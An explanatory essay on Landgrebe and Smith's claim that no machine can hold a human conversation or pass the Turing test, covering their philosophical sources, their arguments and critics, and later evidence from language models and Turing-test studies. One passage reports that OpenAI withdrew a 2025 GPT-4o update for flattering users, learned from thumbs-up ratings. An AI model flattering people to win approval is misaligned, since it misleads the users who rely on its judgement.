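# Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith on why machines cannot master conversation or pass the Turing test

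## The claim, its authors and the philosophers they draw on

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever master human conversation. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, because they hold that anything with AGI would have to be able to converse. By AGI they mean AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence or copes with the human world about as well as people do. They see the obstacle as mathematical, so faster computers and more data would not remove it.

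Landgrebe and Smith start from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator questions a computer and a human being in separate conversations, without knowing which is which, and then has to say which one is the machine. In *There is no general AI*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) quote Turing's figures, which give an average interrogator no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In Turing's article those figures are part of a forecast about the end of the century, but Landgrebe and Smith treat them as a pass mark, and a poor one, the kind of thing software engineers call a "hack". They also misstate it slightly in a footnote, which describes the test as fooling 70 per cent of interrogators. The sentence they quote requires only that at least 30 per cent of identifications be mistaken, which is a much lower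 pass mark.

In the foreword to *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI they think achievable. According to the book's author notes, Landgrebe has a background in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and bioinformatics, and founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems since 2013 for work such as insurance claims and medical billing. Smith is a professor of philosophy at the University at Buffalo. He works on ontologies, which in data science are systematic catalogues of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, and his work led to an international standard for them.

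They have made the case in several versions. The June 2019 paper is subtitled "Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test". A Turing machine is the abstract model of a computer, but they use the term for modern computers generally. In November they revised the paper as *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019). By then they no longer thought Turing's version of the test was a useful criterion for AGI, and they replaced it with a more demanding one of their own. They also moved their description of conversation into a long appendix. The book followed, covering language in chapters 4, 5 and 10 (4, 5 and 11 in the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). The section headings of chapter 5 closely match the 2019 appendix.

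Landgrebe and Smith published the first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* more than three months before the release of ChatGPT, which made their claim a popular question. A bookseller's listing for Landgrebe and Smith (2022) gives 12 August 2022, and the University at Buffalo announced the book on 22 August in a press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). The publisher's blurb for the second edition, however, places the first edition in the same week as ChatGPT. The second edition, which a bookseller's listing for Landgrebe and Smith (2025) dates to 29 April 2025, extends the argument to systems like ChatGPT.

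### What people do by talking

According to Landgrebe and Smith, intentions start a conversation and keep it going. Intentions are their term for the goals people pursue by talking. When Mary speaks to Jack, for example, she tries to get what she wants from him by saying something he will understand and find persuasive. His answer may change what she wants. Sometimes people talk for that purpose, as when they make a plan together.

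People can bring about some of what they want by speaking. A woman who says "I promise to return the book on Friday" makes a promise by saying so. Promising, ordering and asking are speech acts, things people do by saying something. J. L. Austin and John Searle made speech acts a major topic of philosophy in the 1960s. Landgrebe and Smith draw on an earlier account, published in 1913 by Adolf Reinach. He was a German follower of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adolf Reinach*, he recognised that a promise gives rise to a claim and an obligation, and that these are neither physical nor psychological. The woman still owes the lender the book, for example, even if they both forget her promise.

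This is a thesis in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that asks what kinds of social things there are and how they come to exist. In the introduction to the book, Landgrebe and Smith complain that most leading early analytic philosophers had a picture of the world that left out norms, claims and obligations. Their own list of what exists includes drivers' licences and nation states as well as quarks. On this view, a few words can change what two people owe each other, and a listener who doesn't notice the change hasn't understood the purpose of the words.

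Reinach was writing about law. Auer, Miller and colleagues, in *Reinach and the Foundations of Private Law*, describe his 1913 monograph as a substantial work of legal philosophy, on matters such as promise, property and representation, with only a portion given to the theory of social acts. To get from a theory of promising to the variety of talk, Landgrebe and Smith turned in their June 2019 paper to Ludwig Wittgenstein. He had written that there are "countless kinds" of sentence, among them giving orders, guessing riddles, making up a story, cursing and praying, and that new kinds come into use as old ones drop out. He meant this as a warning to logicians who thought that all sentences work in the same way, but Landgrebe and Smith take his list as a measure of how much a machine would have to handle.

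### What speakers leave out

Speakers say much less than they mean. The linguist Jef Verschueren, from whom Landgrebe and Smith take the outline of their whole description, tried to spell out everything implied by the casual question "Go anywhere today?" and had not finished after fifteen lines. People leave things out to save time and to avoid boring each other, and sometimes to be polite or to deceive. Implicit meaning is what they convey without saying it, and the hearer has to supply it from context.

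Landgrebe and Smith draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating and interpret each other on that assumption. Grice divided his Cooperative Principle into maxims, and Landgrebe and Smith pick out two that compete. The maxim of quantity is about giving enough information, and the maxim of manner is about being clear, brief and orderly. A speaker who cuts too much leaves the hearer needing to ask questions. Landgrebe and Smith overstate the conflict a little, because they have Grice telling speakers to be as informative as possible, when he asked for as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The speaker must still judge how much that is, which depends on what the hearer already knows.

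Landgrebe and Smith give most space to deixis, the use of words whose reference depends on the situation in which they are said, such as "I", "there" and "next week". One of their examples is "Let's go downtown", said in Berlin, where the speaker could mean at least two places. They add that between 1961 and 1990 even "Berlin" needed clarifying.

Landgrebe and Smith define presupposition as a speaker's taking some piece of knowledge for granted. For example, someone who says "Let us meet the chancellor" presupposes that the hearer knows who the chancellor is.

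An implicature is something a hearer can work out from the speaker's choice of words. For example, someone who calls the soup warm implies that it is not hot. Landgrebe and Smith borrow this example from the linguist Yan Huang, and they say that a hearer can resolve an implicature with no background knowledge, only a minimal command of the vocabulary. That is true of the soup example but not of the sort of case that made Grice's theory famous, in which a driver who has run out of petrol is told of a garage round the corner. To understand what is implied, the driver has to know that garages sell petrol and are likely to be open. Landgrebe and Smith's definition therefore leaves out the implicatures that would have best supported their case.

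Nobody can observe interpretation directly. Mary can only infer from Jack's reply how he understood her sentence. Two people can misunderstand each other for an entire conversation without either finding out.

### Settings, roles and horizons

A hearer fills in what a speaker leaves out by relying first on where the two of them are. In *One Boy's Day* (1951), the psychologist Roger Barker and his co-author Herbert Wright took some 450 pages to document the environments that a seven-year-old called Raymond occupied in a small Kansas town on 26 April 1949. These included the kitchen at breakfast, the school bus, the classroom during a lesson and the yard at break. Barker tied everything the boy did, even his mental acts, to one of these settings. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a system built to emulate human mental activity would need some part that deals with the "vast and ever-changing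 totality" of such environments.

Landgrebe and Smith draw that consequence themselves, but Barker's work could also support a different one. He was impressed by how similarly different people behave in the same setting. If a classroom makes nearly everyone act in classroom ways, then knowing the setting should make talk easier to predict. Landgrebe and Smith instead emphasize the number of settings, which they put in the thousands for Raymond's single day, and the way settings overlap. When Mary drives and Jack navigates, for example, they share a car and a destination, but he has a map in front of him and she has the controls.

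Settings are social as well as physical. People have roles in them, and each role carries norms backed by rewards and penalties. Two friends talking in private can say almost anything. A judge and a defendant in a criminal trial can say far less, and their roles allow them to say different things. The judge may interrupt, and may order the defendant to answer or be quiet. The defendant may say "Guilty, your honour", and although this isn't a full sentence, everyone in the room knows what has happened and what may follow. Hardly anybody could write out all the rules that give those three words their effect. People learn them by growing up among others who already follow them, and Landgrebe and Smith think this tacit social knowledge is a large part of what a machine would lack.

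The rules also don't determine what anyone will say. Landgrebe and Smith note that judge and defendant both step outside them at times, and that one may always try to shock or "bamboozle" the other. One of their sample utterances, "I contest the legitimacy of these entire proceedings!", would be an example, because the defendant would be talking about the conversation itself and rejecting the role it assigns.

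Landgrebe and Smith describe context in terms of a horizon partly because the other person might do something like this. They take the idea from Husserl, who wrote that people always find themselves in a world of actual and possible practice, with further possibilities surrounding whatever they attend to. In their account, each participant in a conversation has a dialogue horizon, which consists of all the possibilities relevant to that person at that moment. For example, the other speaker may be lying or may report the conversation to a superior, there may be a way out through the back door, or a husband may come home at any minute.

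A speaker's horizon keeps changing during a conversation. When her intentions shift, different possibilities become relevant, so she interprets the next remark differently, and her intentions may shift again. Husserl was describing waking life in general and had no theory of turn-taking. Landgrebe and Smith assign a horizon to each speaker at each stage, which makes it closer to a variable in a process that changes with every utterance and that no outsider can observe.

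### From Paris to Abbeville

The authors' favourite illustration brings several of these elements together:

> After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall.

Landgrebe and Smith count three places in the sentence: Paris and Abbeville, which are named, and wherever the speakers are now. They also count four points in time: the unstated present and three successive points in the future. To understand the plan, a hearer has to put all of these in order and know who "we" are.

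If the speakers are two British tourists in France, Abbeville is the town near the Somme, and nightfall matters because the battlefield memorials close. If two Oklahoma truck drivers say the same words, Paris is in Texas, Abbeville is in Louisiana, and the worry is a holdup on Interstate 49. The places, the reason for hurrying and the useful replies all differ, so "They shut at five" would help the tourists but mean nothing to the truckers.

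Smith and Landgrebe (2021) extend the scene in *Neural Chitchat*, as part of a critique of Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce. One of the speakers learns of a big pile-up on the road. The tone becomes urgent or angry, and one of them grabs the other by the shoulders and shakes him. The person grabbed protests, or somebody tries to calm things down, and the two are now having a different conversation from the one they began.

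The example is a good one and shows that the sentence alone does not settle what the speaker means, but it leaves open whether a machine could find out from elsewhere. An earlier remark about war graves or a mention of the trailer would be enough to choose the right Paris, and people often manage with clues as slight as that. The impossibility claim therefore depends heavily on whether the clues people use are mostly of a kind that gets into words or recordings, which the example doesn't decide.

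### Bodies, habits and experts

Landgrebe and Smith think it misconceives language to suppose that a clever enough observer could follow a conversation without having a body. They draw here on two German thinkers, Max Scheler and Arnold Gehlen, whose main book, *Man*, came out in 1940. On Gehlen's account, instinct filters what an animal takes in, so that it responds to the few stimuli that trigger its built-in behaviour and ignores the rest. Human beings have no such filter. They live, in Scheler's phrase, in an open world, which leaves them badly equipped for any particular environment but able to adapt to nearly all of them. They need some way to avoid being overwhelmed by impressions, and language provides it.

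It does so by giving people some distance from the moment. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with packing for a holiday, using a distinction from Searle. Someone who lists what to take and then packs it is making the world fit the words, while someone who lists what is already in the bag is making the words fit the world. Either list lets its writer think about the journey without being on it. A list can also be given to someone else, and Landgrebe and Smith go on to discuss the joint planning behind cathedrals and spaceships.

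They also insist that speech is a bodily skill, like grasping a cup. A person grasping a cup gets feedback from the muscles in her hand and from the cup itself. A speaker gets feedback from hearing her own voice and watching the listener's face, and she adjusts her words, and even her aim, mid-sentence.

Gehlen draws a very sharp contrast between animals and people, and Landgrebe and Smith do not keep to it. In the foreword to their book they say that machines will never reach the general cognitive performance even of crows, and in the introduction they describe a basic kind of intelligence that people share with higher animals. Crows would be an odd benchmark for intelligence if animals merely followed their instincts. Landgrebe and Smith need only a narrower point from Gehlen, that people learned to talk as creatures with bodies and needs, in a world that resists them. This is a plausible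 account of how humans acquired language, but Gehlen did not set out to show that nothing could acquire it in another way.

A speaker also brings a past to the conversation. Searle used the term "the Background" for the abilities and habits that people rely on without thinking about them, and Landgrebe and Smith's notion of a person's identity is close to this. By identity they mean a pattern of dispositions, which they sort into habits (such as a tendency to fret), capabilities (speaking a language, practising law) and intentions (to pass an exam, to impress Jack's mother). Intentions may change with every remark, while habits and capabilities last longer and shape which intentions a person forms. Most of the choices that speakers make on this basis are unconscious, such as calling a pet a "dog" when "dachshund" and "animal" would also be true.

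People can even hold a conversation without knowing what they are talking about. Hilary Putnam called this the linguistic division of labour, in which speakers use many words they only half understand and leave the full meaning to experts. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of two politicians discussing nuclear power on television. Neither knows how a reactor works, both tacitly accept this, and the conversation goes well until a physicist joins in. Putnam was interested in what fixes the meaning of a word when most of its users could not define it. Landgrebe and Smith focus instead on how speakers know when a word needs no interpreting, and ask how a machine could tell. But Putnam's observation can also count in the machine's favour, because if competent speakers rely on what others know, a speaker can take part in a conversation despite gaps in its own understanding.

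None of these philosophers and psychologists wrote to show that machines cannot talk. Searle came nearest with his Chinese room argument of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle accepts, for the sake of argument, that the answers are perfect, but denies that producing them amounts to understanding them. Landgrebe and Smith say they go "one step further". They set consciousness aside and deny that a computer could ever produce the answers. A machine that conversed well enough would therefore refute their claim, but not Searle's, whether or not it understood a word.

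## The argument of 2019 to 2022 that no machine can hold a conversation

In the November 2019 version of their paper, Landgrebe and Smith give a short argument that nobody will ever build a machine that converses well enough to refute them:

- There can be no mathematical model of how people behave in conversation.
- Therefore no computer program can implement such a model.
- A machine must be able to emulate that behaviour to have AGI.
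- Therefore there can be no AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith give two reasons for claiming that no machine can hold a conversation. The first is that engineers have no explicitly designed model of conversation for a program to implement. The second is that the models machine learning generates automatically, which had worked well for translation, "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue". This second reason addresses the possibility that a program might hold a conversation without anyone having worked out a model beforehand.

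The distinction matters because some things that nobody can design can still be learned. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, illustrate this with a bounded version of the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. There are finitely many programs up to any given length, so a correct table of answers exists for them. No general method can write out the correct table for every length, but a learner can run the programs, note which ones have stopped, and get closer to the right table over time. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that a purely designed machine will never pass the Turing test and that a successful one would need a long period of learning among people. They therefore agree with Landgrebe and Smith about design but leave learning open, so the claim that no machine can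 hold a conversation depends mostly on the case against learning.

### Why AGI would need language

Many researchers deny that AGI requires conversation. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) lists as a common criticism of the Turing test that a machine might be intelligent and still fail it. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two advocates of AGI, define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith object that by this definition a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons is intelligent, because it manages to reproduce in a compost heap. They think we should start from human intelligence instead, and that language is what sets humans apart.

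They also argue from the uses people would have for AGI. A robot that moves goods or clears waste would have to follow instructions and heed warnings. A machine that processes insurance claims would have to understand the documents, and one that deals with customers would have to talk to them. These are good reasons to think that a useful AGI would need to understand language, but weaker reasons to think that it would need to be a good conversationalist, since Landgrebe and Smith allow that the robot could get by with stock answers such as "Yes, master". Their definition of AGI supports this requirement better, because a machine that copes with the human world about as well as people do would have to cope with people talking.

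By 2022 Landgrebe and Smith had gone further. In their book, as quoted in Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), they call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, which implies that a machine that mastered conversation would have AGI.

### The demanding test

When Landgrebe and Smith dropped Turing's own test as a criterion for AGI in November 2019, they did not explain why. This was three years before ChatGPT, so they were not moving the goalposts in response to its success. The more demanding test that Landgrebe and Smith put in its place has four criteria:

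- The machine can converse convincingly for any length of time, and the human can pursue his or her aims without the special effort that people make when dealing with machines.
- The machine does more than react to prompts, and both sides behave exactly as they would in a normal conversation.
- The conversation is spoken.
- The machine can see the human, because it has to respond to gestures and facial expressions as well as words.

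*Tests of Machine Intelligence* records that others had already proposed stricter tests than Turing's, including a "Total Turing test" and a "Truly Total" one. The demanding test, unlike Turing's, has no hidden identities and no pass mark. It measures how much effort the human has to make, which is sensible. But no finite number of trials could show that a machine can converse for any length of time, and Landgrebe and Smith don't say how many would be enough. Requiring sight is also odd, since blind people would fail that requirement but converse perfectly well.

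### History and chance

The main mathematical claim is that conversations lack the Markov property. A process has this property when the next step depends only on the present state:

P(Xₙ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ)

A reply in a conversation can depend on how the conversation got there, whereas a player's next position in snakes and ladders depends only on the current square and the dice. In an example from Landgrebe and Smith, Mary says something at the seventh turn that makes Jack think back to a remark from the third. That remark reminds him of an experience Mary knows nothing about, and he answers with it in mind. His answer makes sense to him but surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can formalise the relation between an utterance and what came before it.

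The example shows that the latest utterance is not enough to predict what comes next. The standard remedy is to treat the whole conversation so far as the present state. The process then has the Markov property, because its state includes its history. GPT-2, a language model that Landgrebe and Smith discuss in the same paper, predicts each word from the preceding words, not just the last one. The drawback is that almost every long conversation is unique, so a model can't look up what usually came next and has to generalise from similar conversations.

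Jack's private memory is harder to deal with, because no transcript contains it. Mary doesn't have access to it either, though, and she can ask him what he means. A machine in her place would have to handle the surprise as well as she does, but it wouldn't have to predict what Jack would say.

Landgrebe and Smith also make statistical modelling sound more restricted than it is. They say that stochastic models, which describe processes involving chance, apply only when each change is independent of earlier changes and the probabilities stay the same over time. Brownian motion, which they discuss at length because economists have used it to model share prices, meets those conditions, but other stochastic models need not. In an autoregressive model, for instance, each value depends on earlier values.

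At one point Landgrebe and Smith compare an utterance to an event in radioactive decay, which is "purely random" and unrelated to anything that happened before. Three pages later they say that utterances are "non-independent", and the story of Mary and Jack depends on this. Both claims can't be literally true, because if Jack's answer depends on the third turn, it is related to what came before. If utterances were independent of everything earlier, conversation would be a process without memory, of which radioactive decay is a textbook example, and so it would have the Markov property after all.

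Perhaps they mean that utterances do depend on the past, but too irregularly for anyone to write down how. That would be consistent, but it would make radioactive decay a poor comparison, because physicists model decay very well. Nobody can say when a given atom of iodine-131 will decay, but about half the atoms in a sample decay within eight days. Landgrebe and Smith themselves give decay as an example of what differential equations can model. In their appendix, they also describe a pattern in how conversations depend on the past. Earlier remarks normally matter less the further back they are, and sudden returns like Jack's are exceptions.

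### Too many conversations to learn from

Machine learning works when the examples a system learns from are similar to the cases it will face. A spam filter, for example, can learn from the many emails that people have already marked as spam. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no collection of conversations could be large enough to train a machine to converse, because conversation varies as much as human culture does. They think recorded interviews are too stylised to help, and that recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa are useless because one side is a machine. In 2021 they described this as a sampling problem, because developers can collect plenty of data on contexts in general but can't get a representative sample of the conversations that take place in any one context.

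In 2024, replying to critics of their book, Landgrebe and Smith added an argument from counting. They wrote that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in our galaxy, and after a few more, than stars in the universe. They concluded that nobody could obtain the data to train a model for such conversations. They gave no calculation, but suppose that a speaker has 1,000 plausible replies at every turn. Four turns then allow 1,000⁴ = 10¹² different conversations, more than the few hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. Eight turns allow 10²⁴, which is at or above the usual estimates of the number of stars in the observable universe.

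The calculation above shows that no machine could learn to converse by memorising conversations, but memorising isn't the only way to learn. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than the eight-turn conversations counted above. Children can still learn to add any such pair from a few dozen examples, because the same procedure of adding each column and carrying works for all of them. Any learner, human or machine, that picks up the procedure can add numbers it has never seen.

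Conversation has no procedure as tidy as that. Landgrebe and Smith can say that it is too irregular for anything similar to work, but then the obstacle is the irregularity, and the number of possibilities adds little to the argument. They accept that machine translation works well, even though there are far too many possible sentences to collect, and that a computer has beaten people at Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

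People, too, hear only a tiny fraction of the conversations they could have. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people can converse anyway because they form and interpret utterances in the light of their own intentions. If so, a machine's problem is its lack of intentions, which more data wouldn't fix. Otherwise, the number of possible conversations doesn't show that machines must fail where people succeed.

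### Hidden interpretations and missing rewards

A transcript records what the speakers said but not how they understood each other. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this leaves a permanent gap in the training data, because each reply depends on how the speaker interpreted the previous utterance. Lies add to the problem, since a successful liar has no reason to reveal the lie.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difficulty of interpretation with the sentence "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick," followed by "But the otter caught it because it was slow." On their reading, "it was quick" and "it was slow" both describe the salmon, which was faster than the smelt but slower than the otter. A machine would need to know how these animals hunt to work this out. In a footnote, however, they admit that the otter may have caught the smelt. The example doesn't test a machine if people can't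 resolve the ambiguity, and a machine could learn from books which animals eat which.

Landgrebe and Smith describe a way for machines to interpret text. Engineers can store a library of background contexts, and the program then chooses the right one for each incoming message and uses logic to work out what the message means. This works for customer letters, where the same concerns keep coming up. They think it could never work for open conversation, because nobody could list the contexts in advance.

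But a model may not need anyone to supply the interpretations. Statisticians often estimate things they can't observe from things they can, and hidden Markov models, which Landgrebe and Smith discuss and reject for conversation, are designed to do this. Children also learn to understand other people without seeing inside their heads, though they can learn from faces, voices and what is happening around them as well as from words. So even though interpretations are hidden, how much a machine could learn about them from words alone is an open question.

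Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and learns from a score, would avoid the need for examples to copy. It worked for Go because a computer can score a game automatically and play millions of them. Landgrebe and Smith say that conversation offers no such score, because "There is no winning". Developers had tried to invent one. Microsoft designed its chatbot XiaoIce to get as many turns per session as possible, but Landgrebe and Smith doubt that talk designed for that purpose would impress anyone. In a 2016 experiment, Li and colleagues rewarded replies for not being dull, not repeating earlier ones and fitting what had just been said, with results that Landgrebe and Smith call "appalling".

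Landgrebe and Smith are right that these scores are crude. But people can often tell which of two replies is better even if they can't define a good conversation, and a separate model can learn to predict their choices and supply the score. Developers of later chatbots used this method. Such a score would be imperfect, but Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no usable score is possible, and they only show that the obvious ones are bad.

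### Machines without a life

The remaining obstacle is that machines don't want anything and have no past. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a silence, which may mean that the other person has finished, is inviting a break in the usual turn-taking, or is engaged in a battle of wills. The right response also depends on whether the setting is a cocktail party or a remembrance dinner. To respond properly, they say, a machine would need a lifetime of experience and something it hoped to achieve, such as making peace or winning. They accept that an entity without human biology might evolve to converse, given enough time and environmental pressure, if it had real intentions and could modify itself as our ancestors did.

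It is less clear why a lack of real intentions must show in what a machine says. Landgrebe and Smith observe that a machine would need background information like an undercover agent's cover story. But undercover agents can hold convincing conversations about lives they never led. They can draw on their real lives when they improvise, which a machine can't do, but a machine might draw on what other people have said about theirs. Landgrebe and Smith rule out artificial intentions because engineers would first need a mathematical model of human ones. This argument depends on their claim about models, so the lack of intentions isn't an independent reason to accept that claim.

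They also pointed to chatbots of the time such as XiaoIce, which had appeared in 2014. Its developers reported that it had communicated with over 660 million users and formed long-term relationships with many of them. Landgrebe and Smith replied that its bland answers and growing incoherence would immediately reveal it as a machine and would keep "any sane user" from such a relationship. They attributed the blandness to the way it imitated pairs of successive utterances from a large collection, which contained many replies such as "I don't know". In 2021 Smith and Landgrebe repeated the verdict but said that such systems "often" gave bland answers, "at least in longer conversations". In both papers they rely on this explanation and present no transcripts or user studies of their own. Their account of the weaknesses may well have been right, but it doesn't show that users weren't attached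 to XiaoIce, since people can enjoy talking to something they know is a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith noted that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, answered only 4.1 per cent of questions correctly on a question-answering test. They gave "Largest state in the US by land mass?" as a typical question. The test measured recall of facts, and someone who is bad at quizzes can still be good at conversation. The result was reasonable evidence in 2019 that GPT-2 was far from AGI, but it was not evidence of a mathematical limit, and later models soon did much better.

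### Whether an imperfect model would do

In the 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith make conversation part of a more general argument. They say that the only way to build AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They hold that no such model is possible because the neurocognitive system is a complex system. By this they mean a system, such as a brain or the climate, whose behaviour mathematics cannot model well enough to predict or engineer.

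William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objected to this in a draft dated July 2023, which he published the following year. He argues that a machine doesn't need a perfect model of a person to converse. Landgrebe and Smith warn that a machine with an inadequate model might answer a cry for help with a routine question or fail to understand a pun. Rapaport replies that people do both too, and that an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the wide range of human abilities.

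Rapaport also distinguishes between knowing of no method for modelling complex systems and no method being possible. Landgrebe and Smith claim the latter, but most of their evidence is about existing methods. The halting problem has been proved to have no solution, but they offer no comparable proof and appeal instead to the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg. Their position hardened between 2019, when they said the task was impossible "given our current mathematics", and the book, where they say it will not happen "ever".

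Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that our mathematics can't model any complex system, not even a parrot finding food in an unfamiliar situation, because mathematics captures regularities and complex systems behave irregularly. They attributed this limit to the "almost certainly biological" basis of our mathematical abilities.

This doesn't really answer Rapaport. If a model needn't be perfect, Landgrebe and Smith need to say how good it has to be for conversation, and they don't. Their appeal to biology also conflicts with their book, where they define mathematical impossibility as holding for reasons of mathematics alone, not because of any shortcoming of "human brains". If the limit comes from our biology, it is a limit on what people can work out, and they would need a further argument to show that an automatic learning process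 has the same limit.

In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) questions whether a machine would need to model a particular person. He compares this to modelling hurricanes. We may never be able to predict exactly when and where a given hurricane will reach land, but we can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but wouldn't have to be a copy of anyone. In the example of Mary and Jack, nobody could have predicted Jack's answer, but a machine in his place would only need to give an answer that someone might sensibly give. Landgrebe and Smith come close to accepting this standard when they measure a machine's accuracy by how often its utterances match human expectations.

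Simon also argues that simple rules can produce complex systems. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that grow, move and interact in ways that are very hard to predict. Simon thinks that such systems, and neural networks during training, may have all seven properties that Landgrebe and Smith use to identify complex systems, including chaos and sensitivity to context.

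Landgrebe and Smith also answered this in 2024, when they replied to a longer version of the case in Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). They accept that a simple system can reproduce something like some of a complex system's output, and they say that ChatGPT's output resembles that of human intelligence "to some extent". But they deny that this resemblance makes ChatGPT a complex system.

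They may be right about that, but in 2019 Landgrebe and Smith set consciousness aside and claimed that no machine could produce the behaviour. If a simple system can imitate some of what a complex system does, the fact that a computer is a simple system doesn't show that it can't converse. They would have to show that the imitation always falls short of what conversation requires. Their reply gives examples of things they think no machine will do, such as answering a heckler with a witty riposte, but doesn't explain why a machine couldn't imitate them.

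## What language models have done in conversation since 2022

ChatGPT and its successors are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-2 was an early one. Since 2019, developers have made the models much larger and added training in which people judge the models' answers. Both changes are relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's claims about what a machine could learn.

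### Predicting from the whole conversation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the next token, and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the earlier tokens in the model's context window, the text it can use at once. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of an entire reply or conversation.

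In a chat, the window holds what both sides have written and any instructions from the developer. Most current models use a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight when the model computes the next one. The weights depend on what the tokens mean in context and on how far back they are. Suppose Jack mentions in the third turn that his brother drowned, and Mary proposes a day's sailing in the seventh. A model writing Jack's reply in the eighth turn can give the third turn more weight than anything in between. Landgrebe and Smith called such sudden returns to earlier remarks "erratic (non-Markov)" and thought they put conversation beyond any known type of mathematical model. That premise is wrong, because models that use attention allow for such returns.

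Landgrebe and Smith also complained that chatbots became less coherent as a conversation went on, because they could not keep track of it. This was reasonable for systems that matched a reply to the latest utterance. A model with a context window of 200,000 tokens, which is no longer unusual, can hold about 16 hours of continuous talk at 150 words a minute. Having a remark in the window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well or that its replies will be good.

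### A reward for good replies

Landgrebe and Smith thought it "impossible to define a meaningful reward" for social conversation. They also thought that no network could learn to tell meaningful utterances from meaningless ones, because there would never be enough examples.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI got round the problem of definition in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They paid people to rank different answers to the same prompt, and trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fitted the rankings:

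P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

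Developers still use human preferences, but they now often have another model compare answers using written principles or a marking scheme. Some methods train the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check.

Learned rewards have faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and the company partly blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of flattery, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to flatter. Learned rewards can still improve conversation a great deal, which refutes the premise that no meaningful reward is possible.

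### Turing tests with language models

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the arrangement Turing described. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. The interrogators and human witnesses were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

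A year later, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, which would be 50 per cent if interrogators were guessing.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
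|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | not tested |

The low scores for ELIZA show that the interrogators were not simply guessing. Both the students and the Prolific participants chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that "most interlocutors will rapidly sense" that a machine is not normal, but this is false for short typed conversations with a suitably instructed model.

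The instructions made a large difference. One version told the model to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knew about internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, the model was told only that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, plus some background about the study and recent news. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses, who had no persona to play, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been given one.

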